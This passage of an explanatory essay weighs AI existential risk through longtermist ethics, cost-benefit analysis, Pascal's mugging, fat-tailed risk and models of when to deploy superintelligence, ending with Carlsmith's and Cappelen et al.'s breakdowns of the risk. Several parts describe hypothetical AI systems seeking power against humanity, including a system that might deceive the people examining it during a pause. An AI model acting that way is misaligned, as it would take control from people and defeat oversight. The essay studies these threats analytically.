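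Thorstad leaves out the most important argument here, that AI itself could end the time of perils. A superintelligence that did what its builders intended might protect people from every later danger. This would explain why this century is special, because the first superintelligence could either destroy humanity or make it safe. But a system able to stop anyone from making a dangerous pathogen or a rival AI would need enormous power over everyone, which is why Bostrom worried that his own remedy could lead to permanent tyranny.

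*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad on an online forum, quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. Uncertainty helps Bostrom's side. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the danger lasts one century and then falls to 0.01%, and a 90% chance that it stays at 20% for ever. The expected gain from our project is

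0.1 × 200v + 0.9 × 0.1v ≈ 20v.

To bring this below v, we would have to give the short time of perils a probability of less than half a percent. Thorstad shows that the usual arguments for it are weak, but not that it is so improbable. He could reply that a two-thousandfold drop within a hundred years is a very specific prediction and deserves a very low probability.

### The interests of people now alive

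Thorstad accepts that some projects to reduce existential risk may be worth their cost for the sake of people alive today. Shulman and Thornley make that case for governments, using the cost-benefit analysis that American regulators apply to roads and pollution.

They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, a far higher threshold than Bostrom and Ćirković's. For the next hundred years they use Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. The combined risk is

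1 − 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 17%,

or about 1.85% per decade. By their reckoning, an American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. That is probably too high for AI, because Ord's 10% is for existential catastrophe, which can include a permanent loss of control that leaves most people alive.

Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year programme that includes new vaccines, better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would prevent an expected 181,500 deaths among 330 million Americans.

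Regulators put a price on preventing a death by asking what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death, they would pay $7 million in total to prevent one expected death. At that value, the lowest the US Department of Transportation uses, the programme is worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that all the benefit comes after ten years and discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. About $517 billion of that would go to Americans alive today, so the programme would be worthwhile even if foreigners and future generations didn't matter. With less cautious assumptions, including a 0.5-point reduction in risk, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

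The reduction of 0.1 points is a judgement, and the programme would fail the test on the cautious assumptions if the true figure were below about 0.06 points. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, and Shulman and Thornley argue that this spending would be worthwhile even if it only made another pandemic like Covid-19 less likely. AI safety and governance would receive at most $10 billion, which would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by about one in 65,000. Huang, who puts the risk at zero, would presumably refuse to spend it, but anyone who thinks the research has a modest chance of helping should expect it to meet that threshold easily.

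This calculation gives extinction no special weight, so the last 83 million deaths count as much as any other 83 million. Shulman and Thornley see this as an advantage in a democracy, because a government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly important would have to demand extreme sacrifices. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed colonies whose residents trained to rebuild civilisation, and voters would soon remove the government.

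Shulman and Thornley think that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist policy would, because it would already fund the most effective measures. The main exception is refuges, which would save few people now alive but might save the species. They would let governments pay for refuges up to the amount that citizens were willing to contribute out of moral concern. Five dollars a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion.

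### Whether unborn people can lose anything

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody who exists or will exist. Extinction would prevent billions of possible people from being born, but on this view that would not be bad for them, because they would never exist.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them psychologically. She is a contractualist, so she judges an act, roughly, by whether anyone affected could reasonably reject the principles that allow it. She argues that only the last two reasons count on this view, because neither a possible person who never exists nor civilisation itself can have a complaint.

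How wrong extinction is then depends on how it happens. An AI that killed everyone would wrong every victim. If everyone freely and contentedly chose not to have children, humanity would also die out, but perhaps nobody would have a complaint. The trauma would be greatest in a slow extinction that people could foresee but not prevent, because much of what they do, from planting forests to studying cancer, depends on someone being alive later to benefit.

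The usual difficulty for person-affecting views is that our decisions change who will be born. Suppose a government adopts a policy that makes life much worse two centuries from now. The policy also changes where people work and whom they meet, so everyone alive by then is a different person from those who would otherwise have lived. If their lives are still worth living, the policy hasn't made any of them worse off, because without it they wouldn't exist. Most of us still think they have been badly treated. Defenders of person-affecting views must explain this, and if they do so by counting the interests of people who can't yet be identified, they may also have to accept that there is some reason to want future people to exist.

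Bostrom noticed that a person-affecting view would also change how fast people should develop technology. He wrote that if sudden extinction took an average of forty years of life from everyone alive, it would be a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty or disease. But if advanced technology could greatly extend life, people now alive would also lose by waiting for it. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7% of the population. If a safe superintelligence could prevent all those deaths, delaying it by a year would save more existing lives than it lost only if the delay reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. Someone who counts future generations the way Bostrom does would accept the delay for a far smaller reduction. So two people who agree on every fact about AI risk could still disagree about Amodei's proposal to slow down.

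### Survival and the quality of the future

Some longtermists think Bostrom's rule gives too much weight to survival. The philosopher William MacAskill argued in his *Better Futures* essays (2025) that people should also try to improve the future that survivors would have. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and would then achieve 10% of the value of the best possible future. The expected value is 8% of the best. Eliminating the risk of extinction would raise that to 10%, but doubling the quality of the future would raise it to 16%.

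MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, give an example in which maxipok recommends the wrong choice. Terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of extinction, which a strong world government would remove. But the government would also make society more authoritarian and less diverse, permanently reducing its value by 5%. If the future without such a government is worth 100, the choice is between

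0.99 × 100 = 99 and 1.00 × 95 = 95.

Maxipok favours the world government because a permanent loss of 5% isn't drastic enough to be an existential catastrophe, even though the loss is five times as large as the gain from safety.

Bostrom's defence is that likely futures may be either very good or very bad, with few in between. He suggested that many civilisations, once they were good enough, would gradually approach the best path. If so, surviving in reasonably good condition would secure nearly all the value at stake. MacAskill and Assadi doubt this. For example, an immortal dictator might learn what was morally right and not care, or avoid learning it for fear of changing his mind.

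MacAskill and Assadi also consider the view that value has an upper limit. A hundred billion free and happy people, with no war and little suffering, might already be nearly as good as a world can get. Few of us would exchange that world for a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better. If most surviving civilisations would come close to the limit, survival would again be nearly all that mattered, but they don't think this justifies Bostrom's rule.

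Thorstad's objection applies to their proposal too, since a permanent improvement lasts only as long as humanity does. At a constant risk of 20% per century, making every future century 5% better is worth 5% of 4v, or 0.2v. If the risk falls to 0.01% after this century, the same improvement is worth 5% of 8,000v, or 400v. So an astronomical benefit still depends on a time of perils, even when no lives are at stake.

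MacAskill and Assadi recommend allowing more time before artificial general intelligence arrives and ensuring that no single country or company dominates the institutions that govern it. They also want treaties on space resources and the rights of digital beings to expire unless governments renew them. Some of these measures would also reduce extinction risk, but the aims can conflict. A single closely guarded AI project might be easier to keep safe than ten competing ones, but it would give its owners far more power over everyone else.

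All these calculations assume that the future would be good. Bostrom considered it an undemanding assumption that future lives would be worth living, but Shulman and Thornley note that some longtermists care more about preventing future suffering than about ensuring that future generations exist. A civilisation spread across many stars could contain far more misery than the Earth ever has, for example if it ran vast numbers of conscious computer programs without legal protection. This could happen without anyone intending cruelty, just as people already raise billions of animals in harsh conditions mostly because it makes meat cheaper.

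Suppose there is a 90% chance that future centuries will each be worth v and a 10% chance that they will each be worth −20v. The average is

0.9v − 0.1 × 20v = −1.1v,

so making survival more likely would do more harm than good. That would not justify killing anyone, which would still be a terrible wrong to the people killed. There is also a much better remedy. If people could reduce the chance of the terrible future from 10% to 1%, the average would rise to 0.79v, and survival would be worth protecting again.

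## How to decide when a small chance of disaster dominates

If enough is at stake, almost any probability can produce an enormous expected value. Take the 10¹⁶ people who could still live on Earth over the next billion years. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving that future is worth

10⁻⁹ × 10¹⁶ = 10 million lives.

A government that maximised expected value would choose this chance over a programme certain to save a million people, even though the money spent on it would almost certainly achieve nothing. Many people find that choice unacceptable even when they agree with the arithmetic. Some philosophers think the problem is expected value itself, while economists and lawyers who work on extreme risks have tried to amend it or replace it with a more cautious rule.

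### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky named the problem in a 2007 blog post, and *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turned it into a dialogue. An unarmed mugger asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet. He claims to have magical powers and promises to repay Pascal tomorrow in extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in 10 quadrillion and values his wallet at about one happy day, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected return is 100 happy days, which is more than the wallet is worth to Pascal, so he hands it over.

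Pascal reasoned better earlier in the conversation, when he gave a one-in-a-thousand chance that the mugger would return ten times the money, but a much lower chance that he would return 2,000 times the money. He loses because he later settles on one probability for any promise, however large, before hearing the offer. If the probability always fell at least as fast as the promise grew, no promise could be large enough to persuade him, but it is hard to prove that probabilities must always fall this fast.

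Philosophers call Pascal's attitude fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a large enough gain or loss outweighs any certain moderate one. Russell (2021) examines recent arguments for this view in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*. Philosophers make such arguments because the alternatives are also unattractive, as Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show with another story in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*.

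You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999. You accept. He then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and it fails and you die that night.

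Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of uncertain prospects must respond to the devil's offers in one of three ways. Someone following a reckless theory takes every trade, which amounts to fanaticism. Someone following a timid theory refuses one of the trades, and so gives up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The third option is to deny that "better than" is transitive, so that each ticket is better than the last but the final ticket isn't better than the first.

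Timidity has odd results, even though it sounds like common sense. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. An engineer changes it so that, when it works, it has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 people and a 1% chance of saving 999. This is surely an improvement. If she makes a thousand such changes in all, each time keeping these odds, multiplying the larger number by ten and reducing the smaller by one, the machine ends up with a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people. Someone who is timid about these numbers must say that this is no better than the original machine, and so must reject at least one of the improvements.

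The usual way to justify timidity is to put an upper limit on value. But then how much it matters to help people here could depend on how much good exists in remote galaxies, because that affects how close the universe is to the limit. Another way is to ignore any outcome whose probability falls below some threshold, but then the answer depends on how finely you describe the outcomes. A 50% chance of ten happy years is well above the threshold, but those years could go in trillions of slightly different ways, each of them below it. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by instead ignoring the extreme ends of the whole distribution of outcomes, except to break ties, though the repaired rule is still timid.

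Another problem with recklessness is that, if infinite rewards are possible, a reckless person must prefer any chance of one, however small, to any finite reward that is certain.

### Why a 10% risk is different

None of this gives much reason to dismiss Hubinger's estimate. People buy fire insurance against chances far smaller than 10%, and a person could ignore every probability below one in a million and still take his figure seriously. The deaths of everyone now alive would be enough to justify his warning, so it doesn't depend on inflating the stakes to make up for a negligible probability. His figure could still be badly wrong, but that has to be judged on the evidence.

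The problem returns when one person asks what they can do about the risk. Suppose a $10 billion research programme would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%, and that 100 million people could pay for it by giving $100 each. Each donor's share of the reduction is

0.01 / 100 million = 1 in 10 billion.

Each $100 donation buys a one-in-ten-billion chance of saving 8.3 billion people, an expected 0.83 lives, which is a bargain. But a donor who ignores chances below one in a billion will keep the money. If all 100 million donors do the same, the programme collapses, and together they have given up a one-in-a-hundred chance of saving humanity, which none of them would have ignored.

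Voters are in a similar position, because one vote almost never decides a national election. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* uses the comparison to argue that working on such causes is no more a case of Pascal's mugging than voting is. The comparison holds if the programme as a whole has a reasonable chance of working. Electoral law guarantees that votes add up, but alignment research has no such guarantee. If the entire $10 billion had only a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of making a difference, the comparison would fail. So a donor should ask what everyone's contributions would achieve together before worrying about how small their own is.

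In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour shows what can happen without such a test. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that a secret organisation is about to release a plague. The brewery that makes the local ale also makes the only possible vaccine, but it is £2 short on its electricity bill, so the stranger asks the descendant to buy him a pint. The descendant gives the plague one chance in a billion and the rest of the story one in a million. With ten quadrillion future lives at stake, buying the pint saves ten lives in expectation. The descendant objects that humanity will probably go extinct later anyway, and puts the chance of that at 99%, but the pint still saves a tenth of a life in expectation.

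Pascal pays, and the stranger warns him that he has more to worry about. Driving to one grocery shop might take him past an embassy, where he could crash into an envoy who is on the way to sign a peace treaty. Pascal replies that the other shop's bright orange packaging might one day provoke a politician into a rash decision, and he hopes the two risks cancel out. The stranger points out that they may not cancel exactly, and that even the smallest difference would decide which shop someone who maximises expected value should choose.

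That is a difficulty for the theory, and ordinary safety work only partly avoids it. A laboratory that tests whether a model will help to make a pathogen can explain how its work reduces the risk and check some of the steps. Someone who claims that a blog post has improved humanity's chances by one part in a trillion cannot do either, and their claim is closer to that of the man in the pub.

### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

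In 2009 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman found a similar problem in climate economics. His paper *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* examines how much consumption people should give up today to secure a little more in an uncertain future. His answer, the dismal theorem, is that under certain conditions there is no upper limit on that amount.

An extra dollar matters more to the poor than to the rich. Economists often treat its value as proportional to 1/C^γ, where C is a person's consumption and γ (gamma) measures how strong this effect is. If γ is 2, someone whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of its present level values an extra dollar 100 times as much as they do now.

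Let Y be the natural logarithm of future consumption divided by today's. If nothing changes, Y is 0, and if consumption falls by 63%, Y is −1. The value of an extra dollar in the future is then e^(−γY). If Y follows a bell curve with mean μ and a known variance σ², the average value of that dollar is

e^(−γμ + γ²σ²/2),

which is large if σ is large, but always finite.

Weitzman's next step is that nobody knows σ. We have to estimate it from a limited amount of data, and so must allow for the possibility that the world is more variable than it has looked so far. Averaging over all the possible variances turns the bell curve into a different distribution, Student's t, whose tails are fat. The probability of a fall of size y now shrinks only like 1/y^(k+1), where k depends on how much data we have. To find the average value of a future dollar, we have to add up terms of the form

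e^(γy) / y^(k+1)

for larger and larger y. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the sum is infinite. More data would raise k and delay the explosion, but no finite amount of data could prevent it.

For example, if γ = 2 and k = 10, the extra dollar is 7.4 times as valuable after a fall of 21 as after a fall of 20, but the larger fall is only about 40% less likely. On a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the larger fall would be 800 million times less likely.

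A fall of 20 on this scale leaves people with two billionths of their present consumption. Everyone would starve long before consumption fell that far, which is why the economist William Nordhaus thought the theorem had limited application. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), he accepted that the choice of distribution matters a great deal. But he argued that the infinite result requires both very fat tails and a utility function in which the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Unlike real people, people with such preferences would pay almost everything they had to avoid an infinitesimal chance of having nothing.

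The theorem therefore needs a cutoff, some worst loss beyond which matters can't get worse. Weitzman saw this himself and proposed something like the value of a statistical life for the whole of civilisation. The result is then finite, but it depends on where we put the cutoff. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a $1 trillion loss, and each tenfold larger loss is a fifth as likely. Each step contributes twice as much to the expected loss as the one before:

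| Worst loss counted | What it roughly corresponds to | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| $100 trillion | A year of world output | $0.7 trillion |
| $100,000 trillion | Everyone alive, at $10 million each | $6.3 trillion |
| $100 billion trillion | 10¹⁶ future people, at $10 million each | $410 trillion |

The probabilities of the smaller losses are the same in every row. In the last row, half of the total comes from an outcome with a probability of about two in a billion, so the calculation has become a case of Pascal's mugging. The decision to count future people, which looked purely moral, raises the recommended spending from a modest amount to more than three times the world's annual output.

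Weitzman argued that a cost-benefit analysis may miss most of the problem if it leaves out the tail of extreme outcomes, or assumes for convenience that the tail is thin. He didn't conclude that we should spend everything we have on preventing disaster. For AI, there is hardly any record from which to estimate σ, the spread of possible outcomes.

### Worst cases and ruin

If the probabilities are that uncertain, one response is to stop using them and follow the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under this rule, Huang's complaint that forecasts of doom have no scientific basis would be a reason for more caution.

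The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers maximin a bad general rule for regulators in his paper *Maximin* (2020). Someone following the rule would accept a certain loss of $99 rather than take a gamble with a 99.9% chance of winning $1 million and a 0.1% chance of losing $100. Sunstein finds the rule more attractive when the worst case is catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities, but even then he worries about precautions that are very expensive or that rule out very large gains. He calls such gains "miracles" and regards them as a mirror image of worst cases.

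Maximin can also fail to give an answer. The worst outcome of building superintelligence is that it kills everyone, but the worst outcome of never building it might be that everyone dies in an engineered pandemic that it could have stopped. If both worst outcomes are extinction, maximin ranks the two options equally, and we have to ask which outcome is more likely.

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues make a narrower argument in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014). They are concerned with ruin, meaning harm from which there is no recovery, and they would apply their principle only where the harm could spread through a whole system. They thought genetically modified crops qualified and nuclear power stations, whose accidents are local, generally didn't. A gambler who can lose his whole fortune shouldn't judge a bet by its average return, because he can't go on playing after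 he is ruined. If an activity carries a chance p of ruin each time, the chance of ruin after n rounds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If every new generation of AI had a 1% chance of ending civilisation, the cumulative chance would be 63% after 100 generations and over 99% after 500. No benefit from a single generation could make it sensible to keep taking that risk over the long term.

The formula is sound if the risk keeps recurring. It applies less well to a single dangerous transition after which the risk ends, which is what many people who want superintelligence expect. The formula also applies to doing nothing. If other dangers gave humanity a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, a century without superintelligence would carry a risk of almost 10%. Taleb and colleagues could answer that we know far more about living with those dangers than with a new one. That is a good reason to put the burden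 of proof on the people building the new technology, but waiting would still be risky.

### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones compares AI's benefits and risks by imagining an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He calls his risk figures "completely made up", since he wants to find out which assumptions matter.

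Americans typically value a year of life at about $250,000, six times what an average person consumes in a year. If AI carries a 1% risk of disaster each year, running it for another year means an expected loss of life worth 1% × 6 = 6% of a year's consumption. The gain is 10%, so people should keep the AI running. As they get richer, their lives become more valuable relative to their consumption. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the loss then equals the gain. If the risk is 2% a year, the loss starts at 12%, which is already more than the gain, so they should stop at once.

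How long it takes to get from six to ten depends on γ, the same number as in Weitzman's argument. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, however rich people already are. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times as high, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction over that time. When γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%.

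The difference arises because well-being has a ceiling when γ is above 1. If γ is 2 and we set the well-being of an average American today at 6, the ceiling is 7, so even infinite wealth would raise well-being by only a sixth. Few of us would risk much for that, especially since ordinary growth would bring people closer to the ceiling anyway.

In a second model, Jones asks how large a one-off risk of extinction would be worth taking. He compares 10% growth with a "singularity" that makes everyone infinitely rich at once, and also considers what happens if AI halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100.

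| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, longer life matters far more than wealth. Extra money adds little once utility is near its ceiling, whereas extra years of life are what extinction would take away.

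In Jones's model, caring more about future generations can make society either more or less cautious about AI. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the weight on the future rises. But if AI also lengthens every future life, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%. A simpler case shows how this can happen. If the same number of people are born every year for ever, doubling their lifespans doubles the total amount of life, so a utilitarian would take a 50% risk of extinction to achieve it. The size of the future doesn't affect the choice, because it increases the possible gain and the possible loss equally. Many people would regard this willingness to gamble the whole of humanity as a reason to distrust the utilitarian rule.

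Jones concedes that his models treat a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population, and that many people would be more careful about extinction. The models also leave out safety research, which might make waiting worthwhile. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the models to include pauses. A correction to that post in August 2025 reported an error in the code. With the error fixed, pausing was the best choice in some cases where it had not been in the original results.

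### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks what society should pay to make it safer. American agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth

0.01 × $10 million = $100,000

to each person, which is more than a year of GDP per head (about $85,000). If the danger is spread over twenty years, that comes to about $5,000 a year, or nearly 6% of GDP. Jones points out that during the Covid-19 pandemic Americans gave up roughly 4% of GDP in lost economic activity to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

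How much we should spend on safety depends on how far spending reduces the risk, as well as on our being willing to pay $100,000 for it. In Jones's main example, spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Counting only people now alive, the best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%.

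The same model can also recommend spending nothing. With some simplification, that happens when

ξ × T × W < 1,

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years available, and W is what people would pay to remove that part of the risk, measured in years of GDP. In the main example this comes to 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, it would be 0.3, and people should keep their money. So this method, unlike Pascal's, lets a small enough risk drop out.

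Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including risks from 0 to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations, but zero in a third of them. These shares reflect the ranges he chose for the inputs, and nobody has measured how much safety a billion or a trillion dollars would buy. One per cent of American GDP is nearly $300 billion a year, whereas Shulman and Thornley allotted at most $10 billion over a decade to AI safety and governance. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was. But his calculation makes it hard to defend spending almost nothing while believing that the risk is 1% and that research could reduce it.

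### The cost of delay

Bostrom argued in 2003 that safety matters far more than speed. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) reaches a very different result by counting only people already alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone else will eventually die too.

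He supposes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone immediately, launching it increases average life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or whenever x is below 97%. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

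The 97% figure is the risk of death at which the average remaining lifespan breaks even. Someone who cared only about that average would accept a 97% chance of death for a 3% chance of living fourteen centuries. But Bostrom remarks that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. Launch can also be delayed, so his later models calculate how long to wait while researchers make the system safer.

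Without discounting or other refinements, his formula implies that we should launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate after it, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the danger. If that work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the threshold is about 19%. Starting from a risk of 50%, people should wait a little over nine years. Starting from Hubinger's 10%, they shouldn't wait at all.

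This result depends heavily on the simplifying assumption that people have an average of 40 years left and the same chance of dying every year, which means 2.5% die annually. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only 0.75% a year, because most people are young and will die decades from now. With the actual death rate, the threshold falls from 19% to about 6%, and someone who starts from 10% should wait four or five years. The same reasoning can therefore support either an immediate launch or a substantial delay for the same estimated risk, depending on the death rate used.

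In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best time to pause is often after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest then, because researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. He advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching that stage quickly and then pausing for months or a few years. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that this puts the pause at the most dangerous point, since a system that could defeat humanity might also deceive the people examining it. The plan also requires a company to stop when it is closest to success, and Bostrom thinks the current leader is only a few months ahead.

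He lists many ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less careful countries or into military programmes. Computer hardware might keep improving, making progress explosive when the pause ended. Governments might build a control apparatus that outlasted the emergency, or never lift the ban. These are reasons to design a pause carefully, and some apply much more strongly to a global prohibition than to a company that delays its own product by three months.

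Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to surgery, but a patient can refuse surgery, whereas nobody could opt out of the launch. He accepts that the old, the sick and the poor would gain most from an early launch, while healthy young people in rich countries have more to lose and more time to wait. These interests don't determine people's opinions, however. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom, who is 58, calls the acceleration he thinks Bostrom is defending "abhorrent" because he fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter expected people to quote the surgery metaphor as an argument for haste and forget the qualifications. The reply was that counting only existing people might be just one part of a more plausible view.

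If the goal is humanity's survival, individual deaths from old age are no longer a reason not to wait, but other threats to the species still are. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs those threats against the danger of launching too soon. If they amount to 0.1% a year, another year's delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. Binder was still surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be "a rational gamble for humanity". He added that selfish actors who valued their own survival should be willing to accept a higher risk.

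## Breaking the risk into steps

Any calculation of how long to wait for superintelligence, or how much to spend on making it safe, needs a probability of catastrophe. Jones made his up, while other writers split the catastrophe into a series of events, estimate the chance of each and multiply the estimates. This forces people to say which event they doubt, but the result also depends on how they split the catastrophe into events.

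### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimates the chance that AI systems he calls APS systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. These systems are advanced (A), meaning they beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans (P), and are strategically aware (S), meaning they understand how gaining power would affect those plans.

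| Premise | Chance, if the earlier premises are true | Chance that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that do, say, more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
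| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The full calculation is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

Each figure is a conditional probability that assumes the earlier premises are true. The 40% for premise 5 is therefore the chance that AI will disempower humanity if AI systems have already done enormous damage by seeking power, not the overall chance of disempowerment.

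Carlsmith called his estimate "highly-unstable". Raising each of the first five figures by about 15% of its value, so that 40% becomes 46% and 65% becomes 75%, doubles the result to about 10%. Few people could tell whether their confidence in a claim was 40% or 46%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10%.

The figure covers only one kind of catastrophe. It leaves out terrorists' use of AI, the gradually accumulating harms that Kasirzadeh describes, and everything after 2070. A commenter in the online discussion *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* quotes Carlsmith as saying that he might add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all six premises. The commenter objected that this still left Carlsmith well over 90% sure that no such disaster would happen, which seemed far too confident.

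### Whether long chains mislead

Multiplying the probabilities of six premises gives a fairly low result even if each premise looks likely. At 80% each, the product is 26%. That figure is correct if each premise has an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, but critics think people tend to set the later probabilities too low.

Suppose four things must go wrong to cause a catastrophe, and that we live in one of two equally likely worlds. In the first, AI is hard to control and each thing has a 90% chance of going wrong. In the second, AI is easy to control and each has a 10% chance. We don't know which world we live in, so each thing, taken by itself, has a 50% chance of going wrong. Multiplying those figures gives 0.5⁴, or about 6%. The true risk is

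0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 33%.

The mistake is to ignore what we would learn from the first failure. Once one thing has gone wrong, we are probably in the world where AI is hard to control, and the chance that the second also goes wrong is 82%. Similarly, if AI systems had done a trillion dollars of damage, that would be strong evidence that people were bad at controlling them. But the damage would also give governments a powerful reason to act, so it isn't obvious how far above or below 40% the figure for premise 5 should be.

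*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that Carlsmith's breakdown may bias readers towards low estimates because it asks how we might avoid catastrophe, rather than how we might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The review compares this with an objection by Soares, who thought it might be more natural to see many separate ways to fail. If reaching safety requires four successes, each with a 70% chance given the earlier ones, the risk of failure is 76%, even though each step will probably go well.

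The opposite criticism is that a chain of vivid steps makes an unlikely story seem plausible. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations. The second group gave the higher figure, although an invasion followed by a break can't be more likely than a break for any reason. Yudkowsky and Soares's story about Sable could have the same effect on readers.

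Multiplying partly corrects this, because the reader has to put a number on every step. But it works only if people are willing to write down very small numbers. If the true chance of premise 3 were 1% and a cautious forecaster wrote 10%, the final estimate would be ten times too high. The two biases push in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger here, so it makes sense to split the risk in more than one way and compare the estimates.

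### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) describe four ways humanity might survive. Scientists may never manage to build AI powerful enough to destroy us (technical plateau), or humanity may ban such AI (cultural plateau). Powerful AI may have goals that don't lead it to destroy us (alignment), or people may reliably detect and disable any system whose goals would lead it to do so (oversight). In their model, humanity is destroyed only if none of these happens.

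Suppose each route has a 30% chance of success, given that the earlier ones have failed. The chance of doom is then

0.7⁴ ≈ 24%.

No single route is likely to work, yet humanity will probably survive. Cappelen and colleagues give their own examples, using imaginary people with different opinions:

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
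| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

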